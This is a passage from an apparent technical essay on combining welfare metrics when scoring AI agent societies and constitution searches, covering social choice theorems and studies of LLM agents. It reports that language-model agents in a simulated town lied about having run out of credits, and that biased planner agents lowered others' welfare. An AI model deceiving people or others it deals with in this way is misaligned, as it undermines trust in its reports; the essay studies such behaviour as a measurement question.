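Two of these rules need an extra assumption. Comparing levels alone would also allow a rule that looks only at the median agent or the best-off agent. To single out the worst-off agent, we must also assume that a transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one is never harmful if it doesn't reverse their positions. The product requires a weaker version of independence, under which the ranking of two outcomes may also depend on a fixed benchmark, such as receiving no service. This benchmark is the third outcome needed to make the size of a gain meaningful.

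Full comparability allows many rules, including the average cost multiplied by one plus the Gini index. But it is a strong assumption, and Shilov and colleagues warn that designers often make it without realizing.

Hall and colleagues' electricity grid shows what is at stake. In their model, a producer's loss is the power it has to hold back, multiplied by a number for how much each unit costs that producer. Suppose there are two producers, each able to export 10 units. The far producer is at the end of the line, where each unit takes up twice as much capacity, so the near producer's exports plus twice the far producer's can't exceed 18. The three simplest rules give these exports:

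| Rule | Equal loss per unit: near, far | Far producer loses three times as much per unit: near, far |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total loss | 10, 4 | 0, 9 |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off | 6, 6 | 2.8, 7.6 |
| Largest product of gains over no exports | 9, 4.5 | 9, 4.5 |

The ranking by sum reverses completely once the far producer's loss per unit is more than twice the near producer's. An operator who knows the losses can defend the result, but one who doesn't could be shutting down the wrong producer. The ranking by product is the same in both columns, because multiplying one producer's gains by three multiplies every product by three.

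The product depends on the benchmark instead. If a contract guaranteed the far producer 3 units, and the operator measured gains from that level, exports of 6 and 6 would give the largest product.

For agents in a simulation, the right class depends on what the researcher measures. Turns of life have the same unit for every agent, so adding them is reasonable if a turn matters equally for each agent. In the trading game of Niranjani and colleagues, each agent has its own private list of needs, and nothing in the game determines whether meeting half of one list matters as much as meeting half of another. Multiplying together the agents' gains over their starting goods would avoid that comparison.

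### Metrics with different units

The same reasoning applies to metrics. In *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (Ebert and Welsch, 2003), an article on environmental scores, two bodies of water contain different amounts of phosphorus and suspended solids per litre:

| | Phosphorus | Solids | Sum, solids in grams | Sum, solids in milligrams | Product, solids in grams | Product, solids in milligrams |
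|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water A | 0.08 mg | 0.12 g | 0.20 | 120.08 | 0.0096 | 9.6 |
| Water B | 0.14 mg | 0.09 g | 0.23 | 90.14 | 0.0126 | 12.6 |

The sum ranks B as more polluted when the solids are measured in grams, but A as more polluted when they are measured in milligrams. The product ranks B as more polluted in both cases.

With temperatures, the sum is safer than the product. On 15 May it is 20°C in Berlin and 27.5°C in New York, and on 1 June it is 30°C in Berlin and 18°C in New York. The average rises from 23.75°C to 24°C, and it also rises if both cities use Fahrenheit. The product falls from 550 to 540 in Celsius but rises in kelvins, because zero is a different temperature on the two scales.

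A product therefore suits metrics that have a true zero but no common unit, and a sum suits metrics that share a unit. If each metric has its own arbitrary unit and zero, Sen's result applies again and leaves only a ranking by a single metric. *Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) treats the choice of formula as a social choice problem of this kind.

The Stability Score adds metrics that have no common unit, so its rankings can change with the units. In the trading game, the score was 0.438 under evolved rules, 0.429 with no constitution and 0.419 under voted rules. Conflict was the share of trade proposals that were deceptive or that agents rejected. If maximum conflict were set at a third of proposals instead of all of them, the scores would be about 0.39, 0.37 and 0.40 respectively, based on the average conflict implied by the published figures, and voted rules would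 move from last place to first. The original ranking was already weak, because the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the first grid world, the evolved constitution did at least as well as its rivals on every metric, so changing the units could not put a rival ahead of it.

Multiplying the metrics would only partly solve the problem. The units of productivity and survival would no longer matter, because both metrics have true zeros. But conflict enters the product as 1 − (fights / 10). If the 10 becomes 20, the conflict score of a society with five fights rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while that of a peaceful society stays at 1.

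A defender of the sum can fairly reply that the weights should change with the units. If the solids are switched from grams to milligrams, dividing the weight on solids by 1,000 keeps the ranking the same. The water example therefore counts against normalising the metrics by convention and then choosing weights for the metrics' general importance, as Kumar and colleagues did, but not against deciding that one survivor is worth 30 units of wood and setting the weights accordingly.

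### Metrics as voters

One can also apply Arrow's theorem to metrics directly, treating each metric as a voter and each candidate as an option. *Beyond Arrow* does this for a benchmark that tests 23 language models on 57 subjects. On formal logic, three of the models form Condorcet's cycle:

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Length of answer in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
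| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Ranking by average position avoids cycles, but adding a model can reorder the others. *Beyond Arrow* reports that Zhang and Hardt (2024) used Arrow's theorem to study multi-task benchmarks and found a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the models' rankings differ from task to task, the more easily adding an irrelevant model can change the overall ranking.

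How much Arrow's theorem matters for a composite score depends on whether its conditions suit metrics. Weak Pareto suits them as long as the metrics cover everything that matters. If they don't, a society could improve on every metric while something unmeasured gets worse.

Non-dictatorship is less compelling for metrics than for people. Letting one person decide everything would be unjust, but a metric has no right to a say. A researcher may reasonably rank societies by survival and use productivity only to break ties, which Arrow's definition counts as dictatorship.

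Independence suits a search well, because it prevents a poor candidate from affecting how two better ones rank against each other. It is more controversial in voting. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls it unjustifiably strong and argues that a suitable modification removes the impossibility. His argument builds on work about Borda's rule, which gives an option a point for every option it beats on each ballot. Borda's rule may suit an election with a fixed list of candidates, but not a search that keeps adding new ones.

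*Beyond Arrow* rejects the unrestricted domain condition for metrics because metrics follow patterns, whereas voters may hold any opinion. For example, several measures of accuracy tend to put models in roughly the same order. One helpful pattern is single-peakedness, which means that the candidates can be lined up so that each metric scores one of them best and the others steadily worse the farther they are from it on either side. If the metrics are single-peaked and their number is odd, majority voting always produces a consistent ranking.

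The study tested many combinations of models, metrics and subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7 per cent of almost 200,000 cases, compared with 66.6 per cent when the metrics ranked the models at random. The result depended heavily on the choice of metrics:

| Three metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All measure accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
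| Two measure accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One measures accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

Cycles are therefore most common when the metrics measure different things, which is also when people most want a composite score. On another collection of 80 datasets, majority voting gave a full ranking for only 40, though it found a single best candidate for another 21. A single best candidate could often be enough for an optimiser, which mainly has to choose which candidate to keep.

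Rankings of constitutions might be single-peaked if the constitutions fall on a line from most cautious to most productive, but nobody appears to have tested this. The four constitutions in the first grid world have a consistent majority ranking, with the evolved one first and Zero-Sum last. The other two tie because Claude's was more productive, the one based on general principles had less conflict, and their survival rates were equal.

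The most important difference between voters and metrics is that metrics such as flour and deaths measure amounts. If a researcher decides how many sacks of flour make up for a death, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the resulting weighted sum, because the sum uses more than rankings. The theorem does apply if the researcher can't defend any trade-off rate and uses rankings alone.

### When agents value goods differently

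Agent-first scoring needs a formula for each agent's welfare. Using the same formula for everyone is simple, but agents may want different things. In the grid world, three agents need wood, while the other three need stone and gems. Economists use the term "indexing problem" for the difficulty of finding one index for people with different preferences.

*The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* (Fleurbaey and Trannoy, 2003) proves that two modest principles conflict when individuals have different preferences. The first is the weak Pareto principle. The second is that a transfer doesn't make society worse off if the giver has at least as much of every good as the recipient, and more of some, and the transfer doesn't reverse their positions.

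Suppose a baker and a tailor own flour and cloth. The baker's welfare is twice the amount of flour plus the amount of cloth, and the tailor's is the amount of flour plus twice the amount of cloth.

| Outcome | Baker: flour, cloth | Tailor: flour, cloth | Baker's welfare | Tailor's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 1 | 6, 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Q | 6, 3 | 6, 3 | 15 | 12 |
| R | 5, 6 | 1, 6 | 16 | 13 |
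| S | 3, 6 | 3, 6 | 12 | 15 |

In P, the tailor has as much flour as the baker and more cloth. Moving two units of cloth to the baker gives Q, so the transfer principle ranks Q at least as high as P. In R, the baker has as much cloth as the tailor and more flour. Moving two units of flour to the tailor gives S, so the transfer principle ranks S at least as high as R. But the baker and the tailor both prefer P to S, and both prefer R to Q. The two principles together therefore produce a cycle, ranking Q at least as high as P, P above S, S at least as high as R, and R above Q.

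The example depends only on how the baker and the tailor each rank the outcomes, not on comparing one's welfare with the other's. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that any difference in preferences between two people is enough to produce such a conflict. Giving one principle priority and using the other only where the first doesn't apply wouldn't help, because only one principle applies to each step in this cycle and the priority is never used.

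The conflict disappears when there are only two people and the total of each good is fixed. The totals in the example vary, from 12 flour and 6 cloth in P and Q to 6 flour and 12 cloth in R and S. With three or more people, the conflict arises even when the totals are fixed. Agent societies usually have more than two members, and their totals depend on how much work the members do.

A researcher can escape the impossibility theorems by ignoring the agents' preferences and judging everyone by the goods they hold. Fleurbaey and Trannoy accept this when information about preferences is unreliable or when using it would be wrong. One of their examples is the black market for kidneys, where prices indicate how much poor people would accept for a kidney, but few people would want to base a welfare analysis on those prices. AI agents' preferences call for similar caution, because a constitution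 could include an instruction to be content with very little.

Another way to avoid the cycle is to define equality in terms of well-being instead of goods, as Bosmans, Lauwers and Ooghe (2006) propose in *A consistent multidimensional Pigou-Dalton transfer principle*. If the welfare figures in the table are comparable, the transfer from P to Q takes the tailor from 16 to 12 and the baker from 13 to 15, which reverses their positions. The transfer from R to S does the same in the other direction. Neither transfer then counts as equalising, so the cycle disappears. However, the researcher now has to be able to say who is better off, and judging equality by goods was meant to avoid that.

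### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The main positive result comes from John Harsanyi, who used people's preferences about risk. His theorem assumes that each individual and the group as a whole rank uncertain prospects consistently, in the sense of maximising the average of some utility function. It also assumes Pareto indifference, which means that if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. As stated by Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, the group's utility must then be

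V = c + w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ,

where Vᵢ is the utility of individual i, wᵢ is that individual's weight and c is a constant.

A coin toss shows why formulas such as the product and the minimum conflict with Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose two agents can each have a utility of 0.5 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Each agent's expected utility is 0.5 either way, so both are indifferent, and Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent too. The sum meets this requirement because it is 1 in every case. The product is 0.25 under the certain option and the minimum is 0.5, but both are 0 after any toss, so both formulas rank the coin toss lower. Someone who prefers the certain option because nobody ends up with nothing has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions, most obviously Pareto indifference.

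The theorem doesn't supply the weights, which is where comparisons between individuals enter. It also allows negative weights. Pitis deliberately keeps this weak form so that a group may count a sociopath's preference for an outcome against that outcome. A stronger Pareto principle makes all the weights positive. The theorem fails if individuals assign different probabilities to what will happen.

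Sen objected that the sum in the theorem need not be a sum of welfare, because Vᵢ describes how an individual chooses between gambles, and welfare may be something else. Suppose two cautious agents choose as though their utility were the square root of their welfare. Welfare levels of 4 and 4 give a total utility of 2 + 2 = 4, and levels of 9 and 0 give 3 + 0 = 3. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal outcome, although its total welfare is 8 instead of 9. Pitis makes the underlying mathematical point that many ways of assigning numbers to outcomes can represent the same preferences, but the theorem's sum holds only for those whose average describes choices under risk.

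Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify adding metrics in general. Kumar and colleagues instead justify their weighted sum by saying that it is easy to interpret and suits a search that needs only scores. To use Harsanyi's argument, they would have to be indifferent between any two constitutions with the same average on each metric. Suppose one constitution always leaves half the agents alive and half the work done, while another has an equal chance of finishing all the work with no survivors or doing no work with no deaths. A weighted sum ranks the two equally, so anyone who isn't indifferent between them has a reason not to add the metrics.

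The Stability Score doesn't fully follow the theorem either, because its formula turns negative totals into zero. The first grid world could produce these two constitutions:

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, every game | 0.3 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Risky, half the games | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Risky, the other half | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |

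The two constitutions have the same average on every metric, and the weighted sum averages 0.1 for both. With the floor at zero, the risky constitution averages 0.2. A search that used the floor would therefore select a constitution under which the society collapses every other game.

### Objectives with different time preferences

Harsanyi's theorem has a further complication when objectives differ in how much they discount the future. Pitis gives the example of an agent that can either work or play in each period. Playing is worth 0.5 and working 0.3, but each period's delay multiplies the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by only 0.9. Adding the two gives:

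| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But the agent faces the same choice tomorrow, and by the same calculation it plays again. It never starts working, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. If objectives can have different discount rates, no fixed way of combining them satisfies Harsanyi's conditions and also keeps the agent's plans consistent with its later preferences. The agent can avoid the problem by letting the weights depend on what has already happened. After each period, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one period of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again before starting to work is then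 worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, and starting now is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent works.

This solution makes the agent follow its original preferences even if its preferences later change. Pitis suggests a compromise in which earlier preferences gradually lose influence. In one version, the agent comes to value an occasional break. It plays once, works for 14 periods, and then plays every tenth period. Under its original preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, slightly less than the best plan's 3.20.

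A search that scores whole games, as the searches for constitutions do, avoids the problem because it never recalculates the plan halfway through. The problem could affect a policymaker that sets a fishery's rules month by month and discounts the catch steeply but the survival of the stock only slightly. Each month, the best plan could be to fish heavily once more and start conserving the next month.

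## How the search responds to a change of weights

A researcher who is unsure of the weights can test how much they matter by re-scoring the finished constitutions with new weights or by running the whole search again. Re-scoring takes less compute because it reuses the recorded metrics. It shows whether the winner still scores highest among the finished constitutions, but not which constitution a search with the new weights would have found, because the weights also affect which candidates the search keeps and rewrites.

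### Twenty-seven sets of weights

Kumar and colleagues re-scored the constitutions with different weights, varying productivity between 0.4 and 0.6, survival between 0.2 and 0.4, and conflict between 0.1 and 0.3. In all 27 combinations they tried, the evolved constitution came first, the one based on general principles second, and Zero-Sum last. They count this as evidence of robustness.

Any positive weights would rank the constitutions in the same order. The evolved constitution and the one based on general principles have the same survival and the same conflict, so the evolved one scores higher by 0.61 times the productivity weight. The one based on general principles beats Zero-Sum on all three metrics. Re-scoring with different weights is informative only if at least two candidates each beat the other on some metric.

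There was such a pair, but the test left out one of the two. Claude's constitution had 21 points more productivity than the one based on general principles and 9 points more conflict, with equal survival. If α is the weight on productivity and γ the weight on conflict, its lead is

0.21α − 0.09γ,

which turns negative once γ is more than about 2.3 times α. The highest ratio in the ranges tested is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, so Claude's constitution would have kept its place there too. If survival keeps its weight of 0.3 and the weights add up to 1, the two constitutions swap places at 0.21 for productivity and 0.49 for conflict.

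The judgement behind those weights is less extreme than they seem. They treat one attack or theft as being as bad as losing 23 points of productivity, compared with 4 points in the published score. One attack in four kills, so somebody who would give up both building projects to prevent one killing should treat an attack as being as bad as losing about 25 points. If every act of conflict were an attack, that person would prefer the general principles to Claude's rules.

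### What a new search would change

A perfect search of the grid world would reach nearly the same result under any positive weights. Another constitution could beat the evolved one only on productivity, and by at most 9 points, so there is almost nothing to gain by trading one metric for another.

Real searches are far from perfect, and the weights affect the route they take. If conflict had three times the weight of productivity, the program would tend to keep and rewrite a constitution like the general principles rather than one like Claude's, although the one like Claude's is probably closer to the eventual winner.

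The weights can also affect the search through the prompt. Kumar and colleagues did not give their rewriting model the formula, so new weights would change only the score and the constitutions it receives. Niranjani and colleagues included the formula in their model's prompt, so with new weights the model could write different rules even before the first game.

The feedback a model receives can matter even when the objective stays the same. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote and revised a program that controls ten agents in a game called Cleanup. Apples grow only while a river is clean enough, and an agent gains a point for picking an apple and loses one for cleaning. After each trial, the model received either the average reward alone or the average reward with four social metrics, including equality and sustainability. Its instructions in both cases were to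 raise the reward.

With the extra metrics, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs earned 2.75 points per step instead of 1.79, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's earned 1.37 instead of 1.14. Gallego's explanation is that the reward can be equally low whether too few or too many agents clean, and these faults need opposite corrections. The other metrics show which fault is present, since too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality. Each condition had only three runs, and the ranges overlap. Still, a researcher who reruns a search with new weights should keep the displayed metrics the same, or the experiment will test two changes at once.

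### A compromise that no weights select

Some constitutions can't win under any weights, even though nothing dominates them. Suppose a search finds three outcomes on two metrics:

| Outcome | First metric | Second metric | Weighted sum, with weight w on the first | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Other extreme | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |

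The extremes have weighted sums of w and 1 − w, one of which is always at least 0.5, so the compromise never has the highest weighted sum. On a graph, the compromise lies below the straight line between the extremes, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line. A compromise that scored 0.55 on both metrics would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

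The product selects the compromise, as does any equally weighted generalised mean with r below about 0.87. That threshold is close to r = 1, which corresponds to the ordinary sum.

The best outcome also jumps from (0, 1) at w = 0.49 to (1, 0) at w = 0.51. The two extremes tie at w = 0.5, so the winning score hardly changes, but the society changes completely. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. If two actions tie for best under one reward, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only best action, and the optimal policy switches to it at once. Adjusting the weights in small steps may therefore never produce a balanced society.

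Ranking the extremes above the compromise, as the sum does, is defensible if only totals across societies matter. Someone who runs many societies could put half of them under each extreme and average 0.5 on both metrics, which beats the compromise's 0.45. But any single society would score zero on one of the metrics.

The same pattern appears in real data. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models of that year hand out tasks to a group of 12 smaller models. Efficiency is the number of tasks solved per unit of cost, and fairness is one minus the Gini index of the tasks each recipient got. The score is the product of the two. Here are two of the models and two simple rules from the same comparison:

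| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Efficiency as a share of the highest | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 0.32 | 36.46 |
| Rule: the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 1.00 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 0.44 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 0.56 | 27.98 |

In a weighted sum of fairness and rescaled efficiency, the first rule scores highest when fairness has more than 49 per cent of the weight, and the second rule scores highest otherwise. None of the 20 models scores highest under any weights, although nothing in the comparison dominates Claude Sonnet 4.

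Here the product picks the first rule, so it doesn't choose a compromise either. Neither extreme scores close enough to zero on its weaker measure for a compromise to win. The minimum of fairness and rescaled efficiency does pick a compromise, Claude Sonnet 4, with a score of 0.49. Moving away from the sum makes it easier for a compromise to win, but how far is needed depends on the candidates. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn that the best policy can be highly sensitive to the choice of r, and look for a small set of policies that does nearly as well as possible for every r up to 1.

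### Averaging over several games

A search that averages over several games can either average each metric and then combine the averages, or combine the metrics within each game and then average the scores. A plain weighted sum gives the same result either way, but a product can give different results. Suppose a constitution produces metric values of (1, 0) in half its games and (0, 1) in the rest. Both metrics average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25, while multiplying within each game gives zero.

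This can change which model scores higher. Multiplying the average fairness and efficiency in the table gives 33.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 32.0 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. DeepSeek-V3-0324 has the higher published score, presumably because Shi and colleagues multiplied within each of their 63 test cases before averaging. If each game represents a separate society whose members get only that game's result, it is better to combine the metrics within each game.

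A floor at zero favors risky constitutions over steady ones, and playing more games doesn't correct this. Suppose a steady constitution always has a raw score of 0.1, while a risky one has 0.3 or −0.3 with equal chances. The risky one averages zero without the floor but 0.15 with it, which is higher than the steady one's score.

The table gives the chance that the risky constitution scores higher than the steady one:

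| Games per candidate | Without the floor | With the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 19% | 81% |
| 10 | 17% | 83% |

Without the floor, extra games slowly correct the mistake. With it, they make the search more certain of the wrong answer.

Even without a floor (the left-hand column), selecting on a few games favours risky constitutions, because a search compares many candidates and keeps the best. If it tries 20 constitutions as risky as this one with two games each, the chance that at least one scores 0.3 in both games is above 99 per cent. Playing more games per constitution does help with this problem.

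Kumar and colleagues' formula applies the floor to each game, but their printed code omits it. The program probably applied the floor somewhere, because the search log lists the starting constitution at exactly 0.000, and Kumar, Singh and colleagues write that the earlier study cut scores off at zero. If the program applied it only after averaging, the gamble in the example would score zero and lose. The winner's score is the same either way, because none of its ten games scored below 0.55.

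Kumar, Singh and colleagues removed the floor on scores in their experiments so that the search could still rank bad constitutions against each other. In one experiment, the losing side's score fell to −0.37.

### A tax planner with two objectives

The best-known experiment that repeated the optimisation with a second objective is in the 2021 version of *The AI Economist*, which does not involve language models. It simulates agents who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Some are much better builders than others. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the program shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner and the agents all learn by trial and error.

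The researchers trained planners for two objectives. One was average utility, where an agent's utility rises with its money and falls with its labour, and agents with lower incomes before tax get more weight. The other was equality multiplied by productivity. They compared the learned taxes with fixed schedules, including a version of the US federal income tax and one from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal in a simpler economy where agents don't affect one another. On the map where the agents can move between all areas, the gains over the Saez tax were:

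| Objective | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted utility | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

With four agents, the planners arrived at similar tax schedules for both objectives. With ten, the schedules differed, especially for incomes between 9 and 160 coins, and rates were lower overall when the objective was equality times productivity. The effect of the objective therefore depends on the society, and a test in a small society can miss it.

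Changing the objective also reordered the fixed schedules. The Saez tax always beat the federal one on weighted utility, but the federal one often won on equality times productivity, mostly with ten agents. The 27 combinations of weights could not have produced a reversal like this, since one constitution always dominated the next. (The comparison isn't pure re-scoring, because the researchers tuned the Saez formula separately for each objective.)

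The 8 per cent gain in utility isn't comparable with the 12 per cent gain in the product, because a percentage gain in utility depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Both figures also compare a learned tax with the Saez tax, so they don't show how much is lost by choosing the wrong objective. Measuring that would require scoring each planner on the objective it was not trained for. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the result suggestive rather than decisive, partly because the ranking depends on the welfare function.

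Rawat also describes a study by Biswas and colleagues (2025) that varied the weights far more thoroughly. They trained policies for the 57 regions of a climate and economy model, with lower global temperature and higher economic output as the two goals. They trained one policy for each of 100 sets of weights and kept the policies that no other policy dominated. Because each policy maximises a weighted sum, adding more sets of weights would not reliably find compromises like the one at 0.45 and 0.45.

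### Experiments with language models

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, ran a whole search under two welfare functions. The game is again Cleanup with ten agents. An AI researcher, running on Claude Opus 4.6, edits the instructions, feedback and helper functions that a second language model uses to write the agents' program. In some runs its target was the total reward, and in others the reward of the worst-off agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, the results were:

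| Target | Total reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 |
| Worst-off agent's reward | 3.16 | 0.98 |

When the search targeted the worst-off agent instead of the total, the total fell by about 1 per cent. The worst-off agent earned 290 points over the 1,000 steps, close to the average of 316. Under the original hand-designed set-up, the worst-off agent lost between 84 and 99 points. The AI researcher added an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a rota for cleaning, in every run that targeted the worst-off agent and in none that targeted the total.

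The total is nearly the same for these two societies, so a search that maximises it has almost no basis for choosing between them. Even a small weight on the worst-off agent might have changed the outcome. In another game, where agents only gather apples, maximising the total already gave them nearly equal rewards, and Gallego didn't run the second target.

The search can also cause a poor result under a new objective. Gallego tried a simpler optimiser that rewrites only the prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the worst-off agent's reward as the target, it could end with every agent cleaning and none eating. Rewards were equal, but each agent lost about 287 points, a very poor result on the measure the optimiser was meant to raise.

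Each combination of model and target had two runs. A single program controlled all ten agents, so no agent could refuse its turn at the river. Under a written constitution, each agent would decide for itself whether to follow the rota.

Other studies made smaller or cruder changes to the objective. *Steering the Herd* (2025) gave a language-model planner influence over the information reaching agents who also learn from one another. Planners that pursued their own biased goal lowered the agents' welfare by 40 to 50 per cent, while altruistic planners raised it.

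In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model act as a planner and set taxes for 100 simulated workers. They varied what the workers cared about, adding a penalty for dissatisfaction with taxes in one version, but kept the planner's objective the same. That objective adds up each worker's utility divided by the worker's income before tax, so the weights shift whenever incomes do. Under one standard setting of their utility formula, ignoring taxes and effort, a worker's utility is 18 at an income of 100 and 8 at an income of 25. Dividing by income gives 0.18 and 0.32, so a planner could raise the score by making everyone poorer. Karten and colleagues report that total work held steady in their runs, so the planner doesn't seem to have exploited this.

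### Constitution searches with a different target

Kumar, Singh and colleagues reran a constitution search with a different target but kept the weights inside the score the same. In the run already described, the opponents of the seven evolved rules tried to maximise their lead, while in the other run only the opponents' own score counted. Both runs began from a hostile constitution.

| Target | Opponents' score | Both sides' scores added |
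|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0.49 to 0.60 after round 7 | 1.09 to 1.31 |
| Lead over the other side | 0.21 to 0.46 | 0.78 to 1.13 |

The second row covers the seven rounds with full published figures. When the opponents were judged only on their own score, they became a second productive society, and the two sides' scores had almost no correlation (0.09). When their lead over the other side counted, the opponents did worse for themselves, and the two sides together were usually poorer. There was only one run of each kind, but the change is large.

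The search that rewarded only damage to the other side lost its strong attacker when it played two games per candidate, and it also drifted towards productive work. The average number of rules grew from 5.6 in the first five rounds to 8.6 in the last five, and the opponents' own score rose from 0.29 to 0.42, although the search did not reward that score. Kumar, Singh and colleagues think that the rewriting model tends to add productive rules, and that this tendency shows when scores are noisy. If so, searches with different weights could end up with similar rules because the same model wrote them.

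The starting constitution can matter as much as the target. In the public goods game, the cooperative side scored about 0.78 when its opponents maximised their own score, and about 0.20 when they only tried to do harm. The hostile run began from a more aggressive constitution, however, and the cooperative side's score was already 0.18 in the first round. The search did not lower it further in the remaining rounds.

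No published study appears to have rerun a constitution search with different weights on productivity, survival and conflict. At the prices Kumar and colleagues give, running five searches for each of five sets of weights would cost between $1,250 and $2,500. Each set needs several searches because searches with identical weights can produce very different results, as their three single-population searches did. The experiment would also need an environment where more work leads to more deaths or fights, unlike the grid world, where the best known constitution sacrifices almost nothing on any of the three metrics. Scoring every winning constitution under all five sets of weights would then show how much a society loses when its designer picks the wrong weights.

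## Ways to avoid or check a single score

A researcher who can't defend one set of weights can put off combining the metrics, limit how far gains on one metric can make up for losses on another, or leave the choice to the people affected. None of these methods removes the value judgements, though some make them easier to see and dispute.

### Reporting the metrics side by side

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten language-model agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could talk, write, give one another credits, steal, burn buildings and pass laws with 70 per cent of the vote. Five copies of the town had the same rules and roles. Four copies each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four models.

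Akkil and colleagues report eleven indicators without combining them, and they split two of these into separate measures. For the economy, they list the Gini index of agents' credits and the amount agents give one another per day. They argue that these are separate properties, since a society can be fairly equal while its members exchange almost nothing. For social ties, they list how many ties the agents declare, how many kinds of tie they use and how evenly they use those kinds, because a closely connected society may still have only a few kinds of relationship.

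Three of the towns had survivors, and so an economy to measure:

| Town | Agents alive | Gini index | Credits given per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 10 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.59 | 4.44 |

Suppose someone averaged equality (one minus the Gini index) with giving, measured as a share of the highest value. The mixed town would score 0.71, the Gemini town 0.40 and the Claude town 0.35. The mixed town would rank first, although it was the most unequal of the three and seven of its ten agents had died.

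Adding all offences into one total would also hide a result about safety. The Claude town had no successful assaults, thefts or arson, but it had the most verified deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had run out of credits when the ledger showed that it had some left. The mixed town had 237 crimes and 12 verified deceptions, so the total would make the Claude town look far better.

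The Claude agents had the most cases, but they also lived longest, so the raw counts are hard to compare. Their 18 cases equal 0.12 per agent per day. The Grok agents all died within four days, and their 4 cases equal at least 0.10 per agent per day. Akkil and colleagues also give figures for only one representative run of each town.

A reader can weigh all this, but an optimiser needs a rule for choosing between candidates, and dominance rarely settles the choice. The GPT-5-mini town lost every agent, cast no votes and ranked at or near the bottom on almost every metric. Yet no other town dominates it, because it was the only one with no verified deception. Dominance also becomes rarer as metrics are added. If metrics varied independently, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other would be 1 in 4 with three metrics and 1 in 1,024 with eleven.

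### Keeping every undominated rule set

A search can postpone the choice by keeping every candidate that no other candidate dominates. Each time it scores a new one, it compares the metrics with those of the candidates it has kept, and discards whichever ones are dominated. Here are the two constitutions from the mill, with their runs averaged, and two new ones:

| Constitution | Flour | Alive | Thefts | Weighted sum | Decision |
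|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 sacks | 5 | 12 | 0.690 | Keep |
| B | 90 sacks | 7 | 6 | 0.700 | Keep |
| C | 110 sacks | 6 | 10 | 0.670 | Keep |
| D | 80 sacks | 6 | 8 | 0.620 | Discard, since B is better on every metric |

No positive weights would rank C first, because the midpoint between A and B (120 sacks, six survivors and nine thefts) equals C on survival and is better on flour and thefts. A search that maximised a weighted sum would therefore discard C, while this one keeps it so that people can choose between concrete outcomes. Moving from B to C gives 20 more sacks, but one fewer survivor and four more thefts. Moving from C to A gives another 40 sacks, but again one fewer survivor, and two more thefts.

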